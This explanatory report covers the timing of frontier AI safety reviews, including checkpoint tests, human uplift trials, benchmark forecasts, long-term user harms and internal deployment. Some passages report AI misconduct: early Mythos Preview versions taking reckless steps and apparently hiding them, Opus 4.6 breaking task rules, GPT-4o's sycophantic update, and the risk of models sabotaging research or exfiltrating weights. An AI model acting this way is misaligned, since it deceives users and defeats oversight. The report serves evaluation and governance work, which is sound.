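Developers can start testing checkpoints before training ends. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, do particular jobs better and refuse harmful requests. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests possible pauses for review before pre-training, between the two stages, before staff use the model for research, and before it gets access to more systems.

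Anthropic already starts its slowest tests before a model is finished by running them on checkpoints. For Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, it ran automated tests on several checkpoints but gave human participants and expert red-teamers a single earlier one, because their work takes longer. The version they tested was "helpful-only", without the usual safeguards. Anthropic then compared automated test scores and concluded that the earlier version of Mythos Preview was about as dangerous as the final one.

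Running an expert trial before the model is finished can save a lot of time. Suppose the trial takes ten working days and the comparison takes two. If the scores match, only the two-day comparison has to be done after the model is finished. If they don't match, the experts have to repeat the trial, and the total is 12 days. If they have to repeat it one time in five, the average is four days instead of ten.

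There is little published evidence that results from an earlier version carry over to the released model. Anthropic stated that the earlier version of Opus 4.5 "performed equivalently" to the released model, but its report gives only the highest score from any version, so readers can't see how much the versions' scores differed. The comparison also relies on benchmarks, and companies run human trials partly because benchmarks don't show how much a model helps people. Two versions could get the same score on virology questions even if one was much better at explaining its answers to a confused user.

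A helpful-only checkpoint can also make a model look weaker than it is. The checkpoint that experts used for Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused biology tasks or did them badly. Anthropic believed this did not affect its conclusions. It also suspected that some faults, such as assuring users that real obstacles would not matter, were more pronounced in the checkpoint than in the released model.

Behaviour probably changes more than knowledge does in the last weeks of training. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes rare cases in which earlier versions of the model took reckless measures to finish a task and then seemed to hide them. Training can introduce such problems or remove them, as it did when OpenAI's updated variants of GPT-6.2 Astra stopped helping with dangerous DNA orders. Tests of what a model knows can therefore start on a checkpoint, but tests of its behaviour and safeguards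 need repeating on the final version.

If developers test a model repeatedly during training and keep improving it on the same tasks, its score on them is no longer independent evidence. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) describes developers using failures from automated red-teaming to improve the model, while a separate group runs the tests that inform the release decision, using tasks kept out of development. The report places these tests after training, so they still add time before release even though the tasks are ready.

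### Reusing earlier human trials

Companies already skip human trials for some models. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes a 2025 rule that required full new testing only if a model was notably more capable or had received six months' worth of further improvements. "Notably more capable" meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition. In May 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview, which it had already assessed. Relying on earlier tests is sensible when a stronger model has been through them, but a new flagship usually has no stronger predecessor.

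Luca Righetti, who helped run the Active Site trial, proposes in an article for METR that researchers run large trials about twice a year, and more often later. AI companies would still run benchmarks on every model, and researchers would use the trials to check whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to what people can do. One trial could cover several models, and companies could pay for it jointly.

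If an eight-week human trial starts every 26 weeks, the first result for a model released at a random time arrives about 21 weeks after release on average, and 34 weeks at worst. Righetti suggests that if evidence were needed constantly, researchers could recruit continuously and observe people as new models came out. Starting a new group every four weeks would cut the average wait to ten weeks. But if the total stayed at about 153 people per half-year, each group would have only about 24 people, half of them controls. Researchers would have to combine the results from several models to learn much.

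Righetti limits the proposal to release decisions that a company can largely reverse. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The developer of an open model such as Apertus can't tighten the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded. Apertus's developers test each candidate with and without its refusals, which matters because users of an open model can remove them.

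The proposal also depends on safeguards that already exist. Righetti estimates that recent filters for weapons-related requests took teams of engineers months to build. A company that started building them only after a bad trial result would leave the public exposed until they were ready, or have to withdraw the model. Righetti advises companies to build the filters early and decide in advance which results would make them necessary.

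### Forecasting uplift from benchmarks

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose estimating uplift without a new trial for every model. They measure uplift as a ratio, *U*, which is how well people perform with AI divided by how well they perform without it. Researchers would then use older models to fit a regression, which can be written as

U = b₀ + b₁B₁ + b₂B₂ + …

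Each *B* is a benchmark score, and each *b* after the first shows how much uplift changes with that score. To forecast a new model's uplift, the company would need only its benchmark scores. It would keep human trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast crossed a threshold.

Suppose three models scored 30%, 40% and 50% on a biology benchmark, and human trials found uplift ratios of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. Every ten points on the benchmark goes with an extra 0.2 of uplift, so the forecast for a new model that scores 55% is 1.7. If the company's threshold is 2.0, the company can skip new trials, apart from spot checks, until a model scores 70%.

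Real results are less tidy. The table shows Anthropic's figures for three models, using critical errors in the virology trial to measure how much each model helped.

| Model | Virology Capabilities Test | Average critical errors | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.7% | 5.6 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | 6.6 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | 4.3 | 12 |

A line through the first two trials' results would have implied that people make more errors as models improve. Extending it to Mythos Preview's score gives a forecast of 22 critical errors, although the marking scheme has only 18. A careful forecaster would not trust a line based on two models with nearly the same score. Adding the third model helps less than it seems to, because the prediction still depends on which models are included. A line fitted to all three predicts that errors will fall to Anthropic's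 threshold of 1.8 when a model scores about 71%, but the prediction is 76% without Opus 4.6 and 67% without Opus 4.5.

The human results behind such forecasts are uncertain too. Vaccaro and colleagues list an uplift ratio of 2.1 from the system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and 1.5 for the same model and kind of task from a later card. This 0.6 difference is larger than the gap between the weakest and strongest models in the made-up example. Vaccaro and colleagues want future trials to have a 95% chance of detecting a dangerous effect, which would require many more participants.

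Larger trials would not help if a stronger model departed from the pattern. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* gives an example from cybersecurity. Opus 4.8 recreated known software flaws 78.1% of the time, and the next generation did so 83.8% of the time, a gain of 5.7 points. But on a test of finding and exploiting flaws, Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of trials and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. Even a forecaster who expected each point gained on the first test to mean five more on the second would have predicted only about 37%.

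A likely reason is that an attack needs many steps to go right in a row. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 89% of the time completes the attack about 10% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Building a weapon also takes many steps, so uplift could rise just as suddenly.

A forecast that included Mythos Preview would have been much closer than the one from Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 was only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview on cyber tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using the method for "a new minor model version". A company could follow this advice by running a new trial whenever a model scored higher than every model in the earlier trials. Most flagships would then need a trial, but many smaller releases would not. Righetti's twice-yearly trials would keep the data recent enough for the forecasts to be useful.

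### How long prepared tests stay useful

A test that takes months to build may be too easy by the time the model arrives. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on six computational biology tasks in November 2025, and the model passed the lower limit on three of them, as earlier models had. Less than three months later, Opus 4.6 passed it on all six. In April 2026 Anthropic dropped the tasks, citing new concerns about how they were specified and scored.

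Opus 4.6 also did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research that the tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five of them first answered that the model could replace a junior researcher, either already or with three months of work on the software around it. When Anthropic followed up, they either said they had been thinking of an easier standard or became more pessimistic about the model's ability. The survey was quick, but its result depended on follow-up questions from the company that built the model.

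A test can still be of some use after models outperform most experts on it. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialities, but a year later the test could still distinguish Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview because neither scored close to 100%. Open-ended trials with human participants have stayed useful for longer, and by April 2026 no group in Anthropic's virology trial had reached the threshold of 1.8 errors.

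The short life of benchmarks makes human trials look less expensive. LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. If a benchmark at that price can rule out danger for six months, a year of coverage costs $5.8 million. Two trials as expensive as Active Site's would cost $3.8 million. The benchmark would still produce results much faster, and evaluators could keep using it to compare models.

Test designers can allow for progress by writing tasks well beyond the abilities of current models. If time horizons keep doubling about every 3.6 months and a test takes six months to build, the best models will handle tasks about three times as long by the time it is finished. To stay useful for another six months, the test should have its hardest tasks be about ten times as long as those models can complete when the work begins. Designers can't easily check such tasks, because no existing model can attempt them properly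 and human experts need a long time to finish them.

AI has not yet removed this bottleneck, since METR rates even newer models as only borderline good enough at designing tests. Models already help more with checking. When Anthropic had Claude compare results across its AI research tests, Claude found grading failures and cases where Opus 4.6 had broken the rules of a task. People had already found the same rule-breaking by hand in Opus 4.5. A model can probably also produce many variations on a task that an expert has written, but this adds little if the original is too easy.

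### Abilities that nobody expected

Preparation is limited because nobody can write a test for an ability they haven't thought of. Anthropic believes that whatever hacking skill its Sonnet 5 model has probably came from its general abilities, since the company did not optimise it for cyber work. Developers therefore can't predict everything a model will do from what they trained it to do. Records of past accidents don't solve this problem because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, they contain no examples of unprecedented events, and a long list of known risks can give a false impression of completeness.

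But many surprises are about how strong an ability is, and evaluators can prepare for those. Anthropic called Mythos Preview's progress in cybersecurity a "striking leap" because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. The area of progress was no surprise, since Anthropic had been testing earlier models for cybersecurity abilities. Tests that include very hard tasks can reveal this kind of leap, and Anthropic found this one early enough to restrict the release.

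Evaluators can also design tests around the harm instead of the method. If a test scores only whether an agent reached protected files on a simulated company network, it will detect an attack that nobody had imagined. This doesn't work for a completely new kind of harm, because nobody would have built a simulation for it.

Finding the remaining surprises takes open-ended exploration with the model itself. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked its own science fellows and outside experts to try to design a dangerous agent with the model, and they found that it gave useful help but that its plans had serious gaps. Preparing tests in advance leaves more time for this work. If a team has ten working days with the final model and spends six on setup and planned tests, it has four left to explore. If preparation cuts the six days to two, it has eight. Some of that time may go to correcting the planned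 tests. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic found mistakes late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model.

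## Which harms to users appear only after release?

Even a well-prepared review is likely to miss two kinds of harm to users. One kind takes months to develop. A person might become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, lose a skill through lack of practice, or gradually come to hold different beliefs. The other kind can happen on the first day but is so rare that a trial with 1,000 people will probably contain no cases. A longer trial helps detect slow harms and a larger one helps detect rare harms, but detecting a harm that affects one user in 100,000 after six months would require a trial that is both long and large.

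### The rule of three

Suppose *n* people test a model and none of them comes to harm. If each user has a probability *p* of being harmed, the chance of this result is

P(no cases) = (1 − p)ⁿ

By the usual 95% standard, we reject a rate as too high if it has less than a 5% chance of producing no cases. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a limit of approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

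With 1,000 testers, the upper bound on the rate of harm is 0.3%. If a billion people then used the model, the test result would be consistent with anywhere from zero to 3 million of them being harmed.

| Users observed without a case | Upper bound on the rate | Cases still possible among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |

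The table assumes that someone notices every case. If only one case in ten is noticed, each bound is ten times as high. It also assumes that the testers resemble the eventual users. If 1% of users are especially vulnerable, a trial of 1,000 typical people includes about ten of them. Even if all ten are unharmed, the rate of harm in that group could be as high as 26%. An ethics committee might ask the researchers to exclude such people, and the trial would then produce no data about them.

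Many of these harms also happen to people who never use AI, so a single case is little evidence that AI caused it. Suppose 100 people in every million have a mental health crisis in a given month, and a model raises that number to 110 among its users. With a million users, the ten extra cases could easily be random variation. With 100 million users, there would be 11,000 cases instead of 10,000, and random variation would rarely exceed a few hundred. Investigators could detect that increase if they had a good estimate of the normal rate.

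### Dependence and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. On average, people were slightly less lonely at the end but also socialised slightly less. Those who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who spent less, even after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores.

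The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes might have come from holidays or the season. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk more. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and daily use hardly changed over the four weeks. Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

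*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to showing cause and effect. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions, ranging from one that wrote coldly and formally to one that wrote warmly and encouraged friendship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

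In the first session, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. But participants' sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and grew faster with the warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The month of conversations also shifted their beliefs about whether AI is conscious, and brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

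A one-day test would have shown only that people liked the warmer versions. Four weeks was long enough to reveal growing attachment but too short to show whether it would later fade or lead to harm.

Other trials have found little effect, or some benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a companion chatbot for three weeks were no lonelier than people who played word games. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a six-week study in which a wellness chatbot improved college students' well-being. The review also cites a survey in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion app, said it had helped prevent them from killing themselves. A small trial before release could easily miss a benefit this rare too.

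The longest study of companionship, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used the chatbots heavily at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who were still heavy users a year later spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. The link was weak. Someone who started out as a heavier user than about five in six of the others later scored only 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being because of continued use.

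The survey could not show which came first, because it measured time with other people only at the follow-up. Unhappy people may withdraw from their friends and turn to chatbots. The study also lost 63% of its participants, and heavier users were less likely to return. About 84% had already used the service for more than three months when they joined, so the study missed the period when most participants formed the habit. The researchers also could not know how Character.AI had changed its models during the year.

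An even longer study, Zhang's (2026) *From “usefulness” to “dependence”*, surveyed 524 Chinese students four times over 18 months. Their trust in generative AI fell at first but ended higher than it had started. A six-month study would have found only the decline. However, the sample was almost entirely women studying humanities and social sciences, and the results were self-reported. All 524 reportedly answered all four surveys, which is unusual for a study this long.

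### Loss of skill

The evidence on professional skill comes from narrower AI systems that doctors have used for several years. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a 2025 study in a *Lancet* journal that compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

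The study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors. Zhou warns that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The detection rate fell even though the later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas and so should have raised it slightly. Other differences between the groups may have lowered the rate, and three months were too short to show whether the decline would last.

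*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting loss of skill. The Norwegian trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% afterwards. The inexperienced doctors improved slightly, but by no more than chance could explain.

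Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations during the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore disappear once people work without AI again. But the confidence interval for experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland, so the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a lasting loss.

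In education, the longest record comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun et al., 2026) compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to work through on the screen. Over the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% in supervised tests but rose by 85% in unsupervised tests, which suggests that students were getting help when unsupervised.

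A 25% fall in the odds means that a student who would have had a 60% chance of answering correctly now has a 53% chance. At the same rate of decline, the chance after one quarter would have been 59.4%, too small a change to detect. Because the platform had new students every quarter, the results don't show that each student's skills declined for almost three years. The growing effect may partly reflect how many of the new students had started using AI, which Rismanchian and colleagues could not observe directly. The 25% figure is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 2% to 44%.

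Some learning losses appear within one semester. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an experiment with about 1,000 students in which access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on later exams taken without AI by 17%. By contrast, The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes a loss that took two years to appear.

A short experiment can also find a benefit. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on tests they took alone, both immediately and a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. The long-term effect may therefore depend on which habit students settle into, which a single assignment can't show.

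A long experiment also does not guarantee much exposure. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of an AI tutor in schools. Although 96% of students tried the tutor, the median student messaged it on only a third of the days they practised. Scores improved about as much as they do with the same practice software without AI, but the trial could not show how two years of heavy use would affect students.

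### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI once released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with a fault that needed almost no time to appear. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

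Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally gave good results. Its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small number of real users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who had the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave the automated and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

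The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The review failed mainly because it did not test for flattery. A longer review with the same tests would probably have produced the same decision, since the experts had already noticed something and the A/B test would have kept measuring whether users liked the model. A simple test could have shown in an afternoon whether the model flattered users. If it did so in a fifth of conversations, a sample of 14 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one example.

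Time did play a part in how the fault arose. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of the model changes over time. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and people may give a thumbs-up to an answer that merely agrees with them. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that early ratings overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm model after a month.

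OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good. Such tests can detect flattery before release, but they can't measure how a year of it affects someone. Users' experience with the April update didn't show this either, because OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### Why a longer review helps so little

For rare harms, a longer trial adds almost nothing compared with public use. A thousand people who test a model for four weeks accumulate 28,000 days of use, which a billion users accumulate in less than three seconds. Doubling the trial to eight weeks would match about five seconds of public use.

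An extra month helps in assessing a slow harm only if the harm appears within that month. A month could be long enough to confirm that people are becoming attached to a model, as in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, but it would not cover a school year or the 12 months between the surveys of Character.AI users.

People also behave differently in a trial. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial had a daily task, and the researchers decided whether they typed or spoke. Outside a trial, someone might start talking to a chatbot late at night after a divorce, or let it write every email because a colleague does. Researchers can't reproduce these habits by running the same daily task for longer, because they depend on events in a person's life and on what other people do.

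Models also change during a year-long study. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. A company that held back each model until its study ended would be releasing models several generations old. If it released them without waiting, the results would apply to a model that few people still used.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit to measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests basing the timing of action on the type of risk. It calls for dangerous capability tests and red-teaming before release when harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. For effects that build up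 gradually and leave more time to intervene, it recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment.

This is a sensible division for most harms to users, since a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can change it while users' dependence is still developing. It works less well for a suicide or a lost year of schooling, which nobody can undo, so monitoring in these cases can protect only later users.

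### Simulated users

Evaluators could save time by having another model play the user. A simulated relationship of 100 conversations, each with 20 ten-second exchanges, would take less than six hours, and thousands could run at once. Evaluators could check whether the model becomes more flattering as it learns about the user, discourages the user from seeing friends, or responds badly to signs of distress. Such a test might well have exposed the GPT-4o fault.

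Simulated users are much less suitable for studying how people change. A model can write that it feels lonely, but it has no friends to neglect and no skills to lose. Evaluators could test whether simulated users respond as people do by asking them to rate 20 sessions with the warm and cold versions of Llama and checking whether the gap in ratings shrinks from 11 points to four.

A related method measures a trait in the model and uses a human trial to estimate the trait's effect on users. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models on how strongly they seek relationships with users. The average score rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale between 2023 and 2025. A company could score a new model this way in minutes and compare it with the versions in the trial. But a higher score doesn't always mean more risk, because attachment peaked with moderately relationship-seeking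 models and was lower with the most relationship-seeking ones. The company would also need a new human trial if models began to cause attachment in other ways.

### Staged release and long-term panels

A company can limit rare harms by releasing a model to 100,000 people, then to 10 million, and only then to everyone. If it chooses the early users at random, the people still waiting form a comparison group, which the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. But each stage has to last long enough for the harm to appear. A two-week rollout would miss dependence that takes six months to develop, however many people took part.

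Staged release also depends on measuring the right thing. The A/B test of GPT-4o was a small staged release, and it made OpenAI more confident in a bad update. OpenAI has since planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users give direct feedback. These volunteers may notice odd behaviour quickly, but they are probably not typical of people at risk of dependence.

To study slow harms, researchers could follow the same people across several models instead of starting again with each one. They would survey this panel every few months and record which versions each person had used, so they would already know how members were doing before a new model came out. They could give the new model to a random half of the panel a few months early, though some of the other half might switch to a competitor's chatbot.

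The panel would need about 2,700 people at the start to have 1,000 left after a year if it lost members as fast as the Character.AI study did. Researchers would also have to keep adding new users, because people who have used chatbots for three years may react differently from beginners. Digital Watch's *OpenAI tracks how AI shapes student performance over time* describes a similar effort in education, in which OpenAI, the University of Tartu and Stanford developed tools for following students' learning. A panel can't clear a model before its release, but its findings on one model can guide the tests and design of the next.

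### Monitoring with triggers for withdrawal

Companies can also look for signs of harm in everyday use. Fang and colleagues used automated classifiers from a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), to search conversations for signs of loneliness, vulnerability and dependence. A company could run similar classifiers continuously and commit in advance to withdrawing an update if these signs increased by a stated amount. OpenAI decided what to do about GPT-4o after the problem appeared. An advance commitment would make it harder for a company to justify keeping an update because withdrawing it is expensive.

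Choosing the trigger is difficult because false positives can hide a real increase in dependence. Suppose one user in 1,000 is dependent, and a classifier detects all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag about 11,000 people, of whom only 1,000 are dependent. If the number of dependent users doubled, the total number of flags would rise by only 9%, and a company that had promised to act after a 50% rise would not act. To detect the increase, the company would need people to review a sample of the flagged conversations, which would intrude on users' privacy because the material is so personal.

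Ordinary business figures could be even more misleading. Zhang and colleagues point out that time spent and frequency of use can make a companion chatbot look successful while it displaces contact with other people. A trigger based only on falling use or bad ratings would miss a user who enjoys the chatbot less each month but can't stop using it.

Outsiders would also need to see the results. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. In the others, the public may depend on companies to disclose their own problems. A company could make its promise easier to check by publishing the trigger before release and letting an independent body see the monthly figures.

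Withdrawing a model can itself hurt people who have become attached to it. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of how users react when companion systems change, argues that such changes deserve study because users' relationships with these systems can affect their well-being. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o quickly because people had used the new version for only a few days. After a year of use, a company might do less harm by first closing the model to new users and then changing it gradually for existing ones.

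## What minimum review window do the slow parts imply?

A minor update needs about 11 business days of review and a major new model about 27, provided the evaluators have their tests ready. If benchmarks can't rule out a severe risk and the company wants a human trial before it decides, the review takes 10 to 11 weeks if the trial is already prepared and more than a year if it isn't. These totals combine published durations with assumptions, and they could easily be wrong by a week or more.

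### Three schedules

| Step | Minor update | Major model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 1 day | 2 days | Assumed |
| First runs | 3 days | 5 days | Partly documented: METR's 1,000 or so runs take a day in theory, and longer when something breaks |
| Elicitation | 5 days (one round) | 15 days (three rounds) | Assumed, though METR's whole process is known to take at least one to two weeks |
| Write-up and decision | 2 days | 5 days | Assumed |
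| Total | 11 days | 27 days | |

Red-teaming doesn't appear in the table because it can happen at the same time as the first runs and the elicitation. In business days, the window is

W = s + max(r + k × e, R) + w

Here *s* is the time for setup, *r* the time for the first runs, *k* the number of elicitation rounds, *e* the length of each round, and *w* the time for the write-up and decision. *R* is the time for red-teaming, repairs and retesting, which was 11 days in the earlier example, where separate engineers repaired three failures and five experts then searched for another 120 hours. The first runs and elicitation take 20 days, so *R* could be up to nine days longer without changing the total.

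SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 business days from first access to final report, including the week before the updated variants arrived. The major schedule is longer mainly because it allows for three rounds of elicitation. It is also slightly longer than the longest access that one developer reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which was more than three weeks but no more than five.

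The third schedule applies when a model does so well on benchmarks that they no longer show it to be safe. Active Site's participants attended the laboratory over a period spanning 42 weekdays, the best-documented duration in any of the schedules. Assuming two days for setup and five to ten for analysis and the decision, the total is 49 to 54 business days. The other tests would finish long before the trial. A company that had prepared nothing would probably need more than a year, as Active Site's team did.

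Many flagship models may now belong in this third group, since METR reports that models outperform experts on most biology benchmarks. METR also reports that companies typically have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, which is too short for even a prepared trial.

A company can avoid the wait by assuming the trial would find dangerous uplift and adding its strongest safeguards. The trial result would then not change the release decision, so 27 days could be enough. This works only if the safeguards already exist and the company keeps control of the model. A company that plans to publish the weights therefore has a much stronger reason to wait for the trial.

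### How much the assumptions matter

The table changes one assumption at a time in the schedule for a major model.

| Change | Window in business days |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Two elicitation rounds | 22 |
| Five elicitation rounds | 37 |
| Three days per round instead of five | 21 |
| First runs take ten days because of a rate limit | 32 |
| Engineers repair the three failures one after another | 28 |
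| Five experts do a final search of 1,200 hours instead of 120 | 45 |
| Evaluators start four weeks of test design when the model arrives | 47 |

Elicitation matters most in the ordinary case, and a company could save six days by having people ready to read transcripts and repair software as soon as each set of runs ends. Slow repairs hardly lengthen the window because most of the extra time fits within slack in the schedule. A much longer final search lengthens it by making red-teaming the longest part of the review. If the company had 15 experts who already knew the system, they could finish the 1,200-hour search in ten days, and the window would return to 27 days.

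These totals also assume that nothing overruns. If each of the three elicitation rounds has a one-in-four chance of taking an extra week, the review has only a 42% chance of finishing in 27 days. To be 95% sure of finishing on time, the company would have to allow 37 days. A company that announces its release date before the review begins should plan for more than the minimum.

### How existing windows compare

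| Window | Business days | Minor update (11) | Major model (27) | Prepared human trial (49 to 54) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's time with Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 8 short | 24 short | At least 46 short |
| Example in the EU Code of Practice | 20 | Fits | 7 short | At least 29 short |
| Maximum in the US executive order (30 calendar days) | 20 to 22 | Fits | 5 to 7 short | At least 27 short |
| 90 calendar days | About 64 | Fits | Fits | Fits |

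Three working days is too short even for a minor update. In that time, an evaluator could connect to the model and do most of the first runs, but not investigate the failures. The results might reveal a danger, but a low score would be weak evidence of safety.

The European example of 20 days is long enough for a minor update and nearly long enough for a major model. Setup, first runs and the write-up take 12 days, which leaves eight for elicitation. That is enough time for one full round and part of another, or nearly three rounds if each takes three days. The American maximum is about the same length.

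Ninety calendar days would be enough for a prepared trial, with at least ten business days to spare. Sixty days would be too short, since they contain at most 44 business days. For an ordinary major model, evaluators given 90 days would finish the planned tests with more than seven weeks left, and they could use some of that time for open-ended exploration.

### When should the clock start?

All these schedules end with a decision about public release, but a model can cause harm before then. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while still inside the company. Someone might steal it, an employee might misuse it, or the model might sabotage research or copy its weights to outside computers. METR noted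 that a company can stop using a model but can't undo its training, so the risk of theft remains as long as the weights exist. It recommended that companies test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, at the latest.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research has argued that public release is no longer the important barrier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, warns that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* explains why internal use can be riskier than public use. Internal systems may have weaker safeguards and may be allowed to change code or control important infrastructure. Staff may also discover what a model can do by using it, before anyone has assessed it properly.

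If a company did the whole 27-day review before letting its staff use a new model, the staff would have to wait more than five weeks. The review before public release could then be much shorter, perhaps about as long as the one for a minor update, because evaluators would mainly need to check what had changed. The company would do more testing in total, but it could do the slowest part while it was still preparing the product.

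annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a precise starting point. The company would send an independent auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90. The company could keep training the model in the meantime. annawang decided against blocking further training because companies would then have a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

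The rule would keep staff slightly behind the newest model without leaving them idle. Suppose the wait is 38 calendar days, about as long as the 27-day review, and the company submits a new checkpoint every two weeks. Staff would always be using a version between 38 and 52 days old. A repaired checkpoint would have to wait again, because it has different weights and therefore a different hash. A company that found a small flaw on the last day might therefore prefer to leave it in. The proposal lets the auditor approve early use of one named checkpoint in an emergency, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage.

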